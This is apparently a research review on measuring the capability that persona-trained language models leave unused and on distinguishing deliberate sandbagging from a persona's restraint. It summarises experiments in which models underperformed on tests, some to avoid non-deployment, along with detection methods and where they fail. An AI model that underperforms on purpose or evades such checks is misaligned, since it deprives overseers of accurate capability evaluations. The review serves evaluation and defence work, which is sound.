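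How well prompts work depends heavily on the model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to do badly on multiple-choice tests, then tried several ways to get correct answers anyway. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Model | No elicitation | Prefilled opening | Five worked examples | Fine-tuning |
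|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Worked examples raised Qwen's score by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by 9. An evaluator who tried only these two prompting methods on Mistral would have reported a ceiling of 31%, less than half the score reached with fine-tuning. These models had an explicit instruction to fail, so the figures don't estimate how much an ordinary persona lowers a model's performance, but they are a good reason to try several methods before settling on a value for maximal performance.

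### More computation, more attempts and more tools

More reasoning doesn't always raise a score. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card (technical report) for Claude Fable 5 that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, at "high" effort rather than "max". Evaluators should therefore test several effort settings.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives scores on the programming test ProgramBench as ranges, 84% to 93% for Claude Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The low and high scores probably come from low and high spending on computation, since other charts from the same release compare the models at different costs. If so, extra computation raised each model's score by about nine points, and Opus 4.8 at the highest spending outscored Mythos 5 at the lowest.

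The computation for a thorough evaluation can be expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, an attempt that uses 100,000 tokens costs about $4, and ten attempts at each of 500 questions cost about $20,000.

Evaluators sample a model repeatedly to find the occasional runs in which the persona's habits don't reduce its performance. If a model gives a correct, thorough answer in 5% of attempts, the chance of getting at least one such answer is about 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

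The checker also has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all 5 along with 5% of the incorrect ones. It will accept about 4.75 incorrect answers on average, so almost half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

Different generations of models need different amounts of help from tools and agent software. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with software that gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal setup that relied on vision. Evaluators who reuse software built for older models may therefore give a new model help it doesn't need, or restrict it in ways that no longer make sense.

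A gain from tools is also weak evidence about the persona. If a model does better at arithmetic with a calculator, the improvement may come from the calculator rather than from ability that the persona had been masking.

### Removing refusals and returning to the base model

A helpful-only model is a version that a developer has trained to answer requests the released version would refuse. It lets evaluators distinguish refusal from inability. Anthropic used one when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns, according to the model's September 2026 system card. The company used the ordinary version to measure how often the model refuses malicious coding requests, since a helpful-only model can't show that.

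Helpful-only training may leave the rest of the persona unchanged, so a model can stop refusing and still give two-sentence answers full of caveats. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, found that training against refusals didn't recover abilities that models were hiding behind poor answers.

Evaluators can avoid the persona by testing the base model, which hasn't yet been trained to adopt one. If the base model knows a fact that the finished assistant gets wrong, the assistant's error doesn't come from a gap in knowledge that existed before post-training. But the base model is a poor guide to the assistant's best performance, because it lacks abilities that post-training added and may imitate writers who know less than it does. To isolate the persona's effect, evaluators have to compare the assistant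 with the same model before persona training.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

To know a model's ceiling in advance, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities themselves. They made password-locked models, which do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Fine-tune a capable model to do the task well.
2. Train a much weaker model to attempt the same task, so that it gives serious but poor answers.
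3. Train another copy of the capable model to give good answers when it sees the password and the weaker model's answers when it doesn't.
4. Try to recover the good answers without the password, and compare the score with the one the password gives.

The capable models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was usually Pythia-1B. In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a few good answers brought scores close to the ceiling, and one answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, it took a few hundred examples to recover most of it.

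On a task of explaining bugs in code, scores rose quickly but stopped well short of the ceiling, however many examples Greenblatt and colleagues used. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely. When they used explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to copy, the score came very close to the ceiling.

Poor examples also limited recovery. Training on answers from the weaker Llama 7B raised the locked models above Llama's own score but often left them far below their ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version.

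The recovery often spread beyond the training examples. Training on one category of mathematics problems restored performance on others, and some recovery spread between subjects the researchers had locked with different passwords. Training on subjects they had never locked was not very effective.

Sometimes people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for this case. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs. It worked much worse in mathematics because the locked model started out imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward.

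These results may not carry over directly to personas. The capable model was trained specifically for most of the tasks, which could make its hidden skill unusually easy to recover. In a toy task, models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it through later fine-tuning. However, a persona might be easier to overcome than a password, because locking trains a model to give poor answers to the same kind of questions that appear in the test, and persona training usually isn't meant to do that.

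### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues made the test harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit-broken models to the ordinary password-locked ones. A circuit-broken model is trained so that its internal activations are disrupted when the password is missing. Prompting recovered hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model.

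Niyigaba and colleagues later tried more methods on Mistral versions of these models, some built from a base model and some from an assistant ("instruct") model. The table gives percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
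| Prefilled opening | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompt beat ordinary fine-tuning by 18 to 34 points. On the circuit-broken instruct model, prompts did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning did somewhat better than prompts. With a prefilled opening, one circuit-broken model scored 61% and the other 25%, so an evaluator who knew how an ability was hidden still wouldn't have known which method to use.

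The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' method, which adjusts attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. They compared a model cooperating with the same model underperforming, found the heads whose links with related heads weakened most, and trained small adjustments to those heads alone. In the earlier experiment with prompted models, switching such heads off without any training reduced accuracy in the cooperative condition by at most 1.25 points. The trained version also gave more consistent results than ordinary fine-tuning, which varied a lot between runs on the password-locked models. The method requires access to a model's internals, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

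### Why one good answer can be enough

Prompting often failed to restore full performance in Taylor and colleagues' locked models, which were built from Llama 3.3 70B. But fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored it in all of them.

A simplified calculation shows how a little training could have a large effect. Suppose a network has learned a strong and a weak way of answering, and each token of a correct 200-token program is 5% more likely under the strong one. The whole program is then about 17,000 times as likely (1.05²⁰⁰), while a correct letter on a multiple-choice question might be only twice as likely. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but a long answer provides much more evidence than a single letter about which way of answering to use.

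Long answers are also harder to memorise. After training on four questions whose answers are B, A, D and C, a network may have learned those letters and still answer the fifth question badly. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest both explanations for why their locked models needed so many more examples on MMLU. The same explanations might account for some of the poor fine-tuning results in the table above.

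An evaluator of a persona-trained model should therefore start with a few complete, well-reasoned example answers that the model could plausibly have written. The bug-explanation results suggest that a model can have trouble learning from a good answer in an unfamiliar style.

### Teaching a skill or revealing it

Taylor and colleagues' fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities, but it also raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding anything. These models may have learned something new, or the training may have fixed ordinary problems with how they approached the test.

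Evaluators can use a password-locked model's password to check whether the model had the ability before the fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues required each locked model to score at least 10 points higher with the password than without it on at least one task, and the password could not hint at how to solve the task. Ordinary models have no password, so evaluators need other controls.

The most useful control for a persona is to give the original model the same training. Suppose ten examples raise the persona-trained model's score from 60% to 85% and the original's from 70% to 86%. The gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 1, so about 9 of the persona-trained model's 25-point gain came from reversing the persona's effect on its default score. The original model also gained the other 16 points, which could come from what the examples taught, a better answer format or ability that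 both models had left unused.

Evaluators can also compare the model with one known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much from the same examples, the examples probably contain enough information to teach the skill.

Evaluators can also train a model on poor answers in the correct format to find out how much of the gain comes from format alone. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's answers and were surprised that correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A small gain after training on good answers is therefore weak evidence that their content mattered.

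If training on unrelated material restores a skill, the material can't have taught it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that unrelated fine-tuning could make some models reveal security flaws they had learned to withhold. But a skill may still be present if this training fails to restore it. Taylor and colleagues' locked models stayed locked after training on tasks on which they already performed normally.

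### Measuring how much a model learned

The speed of learning gives another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Before each example, the evaluator records the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. The model's surprise at that answer is −log₂ p bits, so it is 2 bits if the model is guessing among four options and close to 0 if it is nearly certain. With n examples, the measure is:

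excess description length = total surprise during training − n × average surprise of the trained model on new questions

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer, train once on 100 questions and finish at 0.4 bits on new ones. One stays at 2 bits for three questions and then drops straight to 0.4, so its excess description length is 3 × (2 − 0.4), or 4.8 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 1.2 bits per answer during training, for an excess description length of 100 × (1.2 − 0.4), or 80 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model took in about seventeen times as much information. This suggests the first model mostly drew on something it already had.

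A low value doesn't prove that a model has a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule. They also show that learning the answer format causes an early change that evaluators could mistake for learning the skill.

### METR's guidelines

Evaluators have to decide when to stop looking for better methods. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, and says its guidance on elicitation could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. The protocol is meant to avoid being too conservative, so evaluators aren't supposed to assume that a model could do anything with enough work.

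PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks* summarises the procedure in three steps. Evaluators first do basic elicitation, then study how the model fails, and then make a targeted effort to estimate how well the model could perform if somebody fixed those failures.

Spurious failures, which come from an obstacle somebody could easily remove, are difficult to identify. Likely examples are a badly formatted command and a persona's habit of stopping to ask whether the user is happy so far. METR warns that evaluators may overestimate a model's capabilities if they treat real failures as spurious. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks and 15 of its failures look spurious. Counting all 15 as successes gives 75%, but if five of those runs would have failed later anyway, the right figure is 70%. Fixing the obstacle and rerunning the tasks is safer than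 adjusting the score by hand.

### Which versions companies test

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share weights. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, but now lets organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity apply for access to Mythos.

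The version tested can completely change the result. Mowshowitz notes that Fable's classifiers, programs that screen its use, block the ProgramBench tasks on which Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%. Fable users can't get that performance, even though the weights can produce it. Changing the model's persona wouldn't remove the block, because the classifiers are separate from the model.

For the previous release, Anthropic ran its risk evaluations on Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards, which is a sensible choice for estimating maximal performance. METR also tested Mythos 5.1. Typical performance also depends on the company's product, and Anthropic found that safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November system card again includes a METR report on the less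 restricted version, Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability in terms of maximal performance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This ability met the company's "Critical" threshold. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation would be a poor test of this ability because the model would lack those tools.

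Tests can also change after a model's release. Nineteen days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put results on the new versions in an appendix. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with a later model requires results from the same version of each test.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks "without additional mitigations". Evaluators can't tell whether a model has reached such a level if safeguards prevent it from attempting the task. The framework calls for checks throughout a model's life, which is sensible because better prompts and software can raise maximal performance after release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the four areas the framework covers: chemical, biological, radiological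 and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation.

### Elicitation duties in the European Union

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), suitable measures include adjusting computation and rate limits, and using scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

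The institute also compared how eight developers report their practice. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and "pass@5" results in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

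The code requires evaluations to match both likely misusers and expected use, which can call for quite different tests. For a brief, friendly shopping assistant, expected use means short conversations with the persona in place and perhaps one tool for searching the catalogue. A capable misuser might fine-tune the persona away and connect the model to a command line. A developer that plans to publish the weights should include that fine-tuning in its own tests, because it can't prevent anyone from doing it later.

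## How can deliberate underperformance be told apart from a persona's restraint?

The best clue to whether a model is deliberately underperforming is what makes its score change. A model with a modest or brief persona gives weaker answers to everybody, while a model that sandbags does worse when it expects a high score to have bad consequences. Researchers have found several ways to recover a withheld ability, but these methods can also recover ability that a persona leaves unused, so a higher score doesn't explain why the first one was low. The clearest test would vary the stakes and the persona separately in the same model, but nobody seems to have published one.

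### Underperformance with a reason

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and safety refusals because sandbagging is strategic and depends on the context. A refusal is open, so an evaluator can count it. A modest persona may obscure the right answer with doubts, and a brief one may give only half of it. A sandbagging model gives a poor answer because a good one would hinder something, such as its own deployment. All of these responses can receive the same score.

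The strategy can also be the developer's. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) point out that a company might try to avoid release restrictions by understating what its model can do. They credit van der Weij and colleagues (2024) with the first formal study of sandbagging, which found that models of the time could fail chosen evaluations while keeping their general performance when people prompted or fine-tuned them to do so.

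Later in 2024, Meinke and colleagues tested models that had no such instruction. As Tice and colleagues describe the scenario, the model receives a system prompt to do its best on a mathematics test. While looking through files, it can find a note in which a developer warns that the model will not be deployed if it does too well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 all underperformed. Tice and colleagues adapted the scenario and found the same behaviour in Mistral Large.

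According to Tice and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed to be helpful, a goal it had acquired in training. Helpfulness is part of the character Anthropic trains its models to have. So a persona can motivate sandbagging, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a low score comes from the persona or a strategy but not both.

More recent work supports this. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model data-analysis questions, some with a note describing the task as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, on which a high score would indicate that the model could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note, and on 96% after further training taught it that the evaluation was consequential and would penalise high performance.

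In all these experiments, the researchers showed the model a reason to fail. The results are good evidence that models can sandbag without an instruction to do so when the stakes are stated explicitly. They are much weaker evidence about how often current models sandbag in ordinary evaluations, which contain no such reason.

Asking a model whether it underperformed deliberately isn't a reliable test, because some models confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary assistant, falsely confessed on three of them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions. A persona that plays down its own skills might be especially prone to false confessions.

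### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may benefit from appearing impaired. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) describes performance validity tests, short tasks that help an examiner judge whether someone is making enough effort. Some use forced-choice questions. As Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness*, people who can't answer these questions have to guess, so they score at about chance. Someone who scores well below chance must be recognising right answers and avoiding them.

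On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.33. A score of 12 is 13 points below the average, or about 3 standard deviations. A guesser would do that badly only about once in a thousand tests.

A model that declines half the questions and guesses on the rest will get 12 or 13 right without deliberately underperforming, so evaluators should leave refusals out of this calculation. They should also avoid questions that invite a common misconception, because an honestly misinformed model will do worse than one that guesses.

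The answer key matters too. If D is the right answer to only 12 of the 100 questions, a model that always picks D scores 12 without knowing anything. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, turn this into a general rule. Let p be the share of questions for which a given letter is correct, and q the share of the time that the model picks that letter. If its choices have nothing to do with the right answers, then:

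expected score = p(A)q(A) + p(B)q(B) + p(C)q(C) + p(D)q(D)

This is an average of the four values of p, so it can't be lower than the smallest, which was 23.7% on Gan and colleagues' test. A score clearly below that is strong evidence that the model used its knowledge to avoid right answers. Such a score doesn't prove a motive, since the model may have been following an instruction.

A modest or brief persona has no obvious way of scoring below chance on multiple-choice questions, so a score clearly below chance is strong evidence against ordinary restraint. Very little can be concluded without such a score, because a model that knows 95 answers and deliberately misses 40 of them scores 55, which looks like partial knowledge. Cacioli notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake impairment, and that clinicians usually combine several tests.

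### Why small models passed the test

Cacioli tried the test in April 2026 on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. Cacioli used the system prompt to instruct them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 model-subject combinations scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

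Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to do badly, and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, but mainly by choosing letters from the middle of the list, picking E 32% of the time and F 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 points.

Two of the models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%. The two models apparently didn't treat "underperform" as a request to find the right answer and choose another.

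Llama's preference for certain letters suggested a different signal of deliberate underperformance. In a second study that month, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) reordered the answer options to check whether Llama was choosing by letter or by content. Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% after reordering. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

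The proposed measure is the entropy of the answers, which describes how evenly a model spreads its choices. With k options, the normalised version is:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that go to option i. The result is 1 if the model uses every letter equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. For a four-option test, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 0.68. Llama's entropy on the ten-option questions fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was prompted to underperform. Qwen did not follow the instruction, and its entropy stayed at 0.97.

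This check takes little compute and needs only the model's answers. But it has so far worked on one model with one very explicit instruction, and Cacioli doesn't know how often other unusual prompts would trigger it. It would miss a model that chose its wrong answers by their content. The pattern was clear only in the overall distribution, because Llama kept the same letter on just 37% of individual questions after the options moved.

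### What larger models did

Gan and colleagues gave larger models 250 four-option questions and asked them to answer at a set percentage of their ability. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | Not tested |

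A model that scores 1.2% gets only three of the 250 questions right, which it can do only if it recognises nearly all the right answers. So the below-chance test can catch a capable model that fails crudely on request. Neither model came close to the score it was asked for, but a model with its own reason to underperform might choose a less conspicuous one.

In the same study, GPT-5.6 scored 97.6% when asked to imitate a weak model, 32% when asked to answer as a beginner student, and 96.8% with neither request. As the beginner, it spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters, so both its score and its choice of letters looked like those of a model that knew very little. Qwen3.5-4B fell only from 90% to 84% with the beginner persona.

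Neither the below-chance test nor the entropy test would flag GPT-5.6 when it plays a beginner. That is the right result for an evaluator who wants to avoid mistaking a persona for sandbagging, but both tests would also miss a model that strategically failed in the same way.

The difficulty of the questions a model misses can also help reveal deliberate underperformance. Gan and colleagues trained a model to score about as low as a naturally weaker one. The weaker model got 83% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones right. The model with the lowered score got 78% and 41% right, so it missed fewer hard questions than expected for its overall score. It also gave its most frequent answer letter 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the weaker model. Two people who sorted the written answers by type of mistake found almost no difference between the two models on these reasoning questions,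 so statistics over many answers distinguished the models better than reading answers individually.

A persona might not produce such an odd profile. Brevity probably hurts a model's performance most on questions that need several steps, which weaker models often miss too.

### A contest between two teams

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues tested how well people could detect sandbagging when they didn't know the answer. A red team prepared five models. Two of them did worse on some tasks unless their prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though two had quirks, such as using too many double negatives or suddenly switching languages. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The team could compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest.

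The blue team had 160 person-hours before it was allowed to train the models, and 80 more afterward. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
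| Maple | Benign, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average. A correct classification counted only if the team reported at least 90% confidence, which probably encouraged it to overstate its confidence.

Reading the answers led to many false alarms. An automated tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more of it because it was larger, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the team declared it the only one fit for release.

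The team also tried many prompts, including some that it didn't expect to help an honest model, such as Bible verses. Benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Trying to get the models to incriminate themselves worked no better.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, worked best in the first phase. The team trained its probes on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play either an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them in Baobab and Oak. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's readings.

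Once the team was allowed to train the models, it detected Cedar's underperformance, because training on a single worked answer raised Cedar's score sharply and usually improved its scores on other tests. Oak was weak only on a set of computer-security puzzles, and the team ran out of time before it could train on them. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's puzzle score, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it. A later check found that training on one worked puzzle would have raised that score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The gain from training can therefore greatly overstate how much ability a model was hiding.

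Training was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, because Baobab, a benign model, also gained 10 points on a hard science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from the evaluation even if they don't suspect sandbagging.

The false alarms matter especially when testing persona-trained models. A persona consists largely of habits such as hedging, repeating the question or apologising, and the benign models' odd habits were enough to make them seem to be underperforming deliberately. The contest had only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial game, so it was too small to estimate how often such errors occur.

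### Disturbing the network

Tice and colleagues proposed adding small random changes to a model's weights. This should normally make a model worse. If the model is sandbagging, however, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it does much harm to the ability itself. They measured the effect as:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to answer correctly, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models instructed or trained to underperform. Some of the improvement is luck, because the best score is chosen from about 100 noise levels in each of five trials.

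Mistral Large's ratio was 1.52 in the scenario with the developer's note. When Tice and colleagues reversed the note, so that a poor score would prevent deployment, the ratio was 1.08. The task and the instruction to do well stayed the same, which is good evidence that the consequence attached to the score caused the difference.

Later results for noise were less encouraging. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't, a difference too small to be much use. Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to four models that had been instructed to fail an academic knowledge test. The noise raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 56% but slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's.

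Noise may also restore ability that a persona masks, since it could disrupt a habit of brevity as easily as a strategy of underperforming. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise doesn't distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to draw out a model's best performance.

Training can help even when evaluators have no perfect answers for the model to copy. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) cites a method by Ryd and colleagues that fine-tunes the model on weak demonstrations and then uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning presumably gets the model to make a real attempt, which reinforcement learning can then reward.

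### Signs inside the model

Niyigaba and colleagues based their attention-head method on a sign of sandbagging inside the model. They grouped heads whose activity varied together when the model answered honestly. When the prompt told the model to fail, the links within these groups became sparser in all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups. The share of possible links that fell within a group dropped by between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points.

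Adjusting the heads that had lost the most links recovered much of the ability. On the academic knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 17% to 77%, Mistral-24B from 24% to 71%, Qwen3-32B from 27% to 70% and GPT-OSS-20B from 47% to 64%.

Tan and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations could often account for the underperformance. They identified it much as one would a persona vector, by comparing the model's average activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. They then set the model's position along this direction to its honest value at one layer while it answered. In 33 runs on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this closed a median of 96% of the gap between the sandbagging and honest scores, and at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the runs.

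Tan and colleagues argue that early layers encode the intention to fail, which a later layer uses to determine the answer. An edit therefore has to be made at the right layer, because it is overwritten if made too early and doesn't change the answer if made too late. The method failed in all 15 runs on circuit-broken models, where the training to underperform had altered many layers at once. In those models, the researchers recovered all of the lost performance by inserting stored attention data from a prompt that contained the password. Data from a prompt with a wrong password of the same form worked just as well.

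Both techniques start from a condition in which the researchers know the model is answering honestly, which somebody testing an unfamiliar model may not have. It is also unclear whether the internal signs are specific to sandbagging. Rewording an honest prompt is a weak control, because a prompt asking for brevity or for a beginner's answers might loosen the same links or yield a similar direction.

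### Separating modesty from strategy

Changing the stakes is probably the most informative test. Tice and colleagues' reversed note is the best example, because both versions mention deployment and differ mainly in which result prevents it. A note about dangerous capabilities, like the one in *Propensities Please*, is harder to interpret because a careful persona might hold back after reading it without trying to protect its own future.

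Underperformance that varies by topic is weaker evidence of sandbagging. Oak underperformed only on security puzzles, but a cautious persona may also be more hesitant about security or medicine than about history. A low score across all topics doesn't rule out sandbagging either, since Cedar did badly on many. It would help to compare questions that need the same knowledge but differ in how dangerous they sound.

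*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening models' awareness of a test made them underperform more. The exception was programming, where models stated in their reasoning that they would sandbag but then wrote correct code. By contrast, when Cacioli told three small models that they were taking a high-stakes test under close scrutiny, their scores changed by at most about two points in any subject. A persona can also respond to exam-like wording, perhaps by becoming terser, so evaluators should vary the format separately from whether the prompt mentions a test.

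If the persona causes the restraint, changing the persona should change the score. Existing experiments mostly add a persona instead of removing one. In Cacioli's first study, prompting Llama 3 8B to play a struggling student changed its scores by at most five points, while instructing it to underperform lowered them by 11 to 19. This difference comes from one small model, and it doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator removed a trained persona.

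An evaluator could combine the two most useful changes. The table shows invented scores for three models that could each reach 80%.

| Persona | Consequence | Modest persona | Sandbagging | Sandbagging because of the persona's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place | High scores prevent release | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In place | Low scores prevent release | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Removed | High scores prevent release | 80% | 60% | 80% |
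| Removed | Low scores prevent release | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first row can't distinguish the models, and a test of the persona alone couldn't distinguish the first model from the third, but all four conditions together can. Removing a trained persona usually means going back to the original model or fine-tuning, which may change other things too. The test also works only if the model treats the notes as true. If a sandbagging model ignored them and kept failing, it would score 60% in every row, and the evaluator might conclude that it had lost the ability.

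## How should an evaluator measure and report the gap?

An evaluator should test the persona-trained model and the model it was trained from on the same questions, once at default settings and once with equal elicitation for both. A third model, trained on the same conversations without the persona, helps separate the persona's effect from that of the extra training. The elicited scores need the most care because the best result of a long search is partly luck, and even a score that luck hasn't inflated is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

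### Original, control and persona

Suppose the three models get these (invented) scores:

| Model | Default settings (T) | Elicited (M) | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Control, trained on plain replies | 78 | 89 | 11 |
| Persona-trained | 70 | 89 | 19 |

Between the original and the persona-trained model, the everyday score fell by 10 points, the elicited score fell by 1, and the gap grew by 9. These changes always add up:

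fall in T = fall in M + growth in G

So of the 10 points that everyday users lost, 9 reflect masked ability and 1 reflects damaged ability. This split assumes that elicitation worked equally well on both models. If the evaluator's methods missed one more point of ability in the persona-trained model than in the original, nothing was damaged.

The control also lost a point of elicited performance, so that loss came from the training conversations or the training process, not the persona. At default settings the control lost 2 points, so the persona itself accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost. The control's replies should match the persona's in content and length, and its training should use the same settings. The no-tone and cold controls in the research on warmth produced different results partly because they differed in more than tone.

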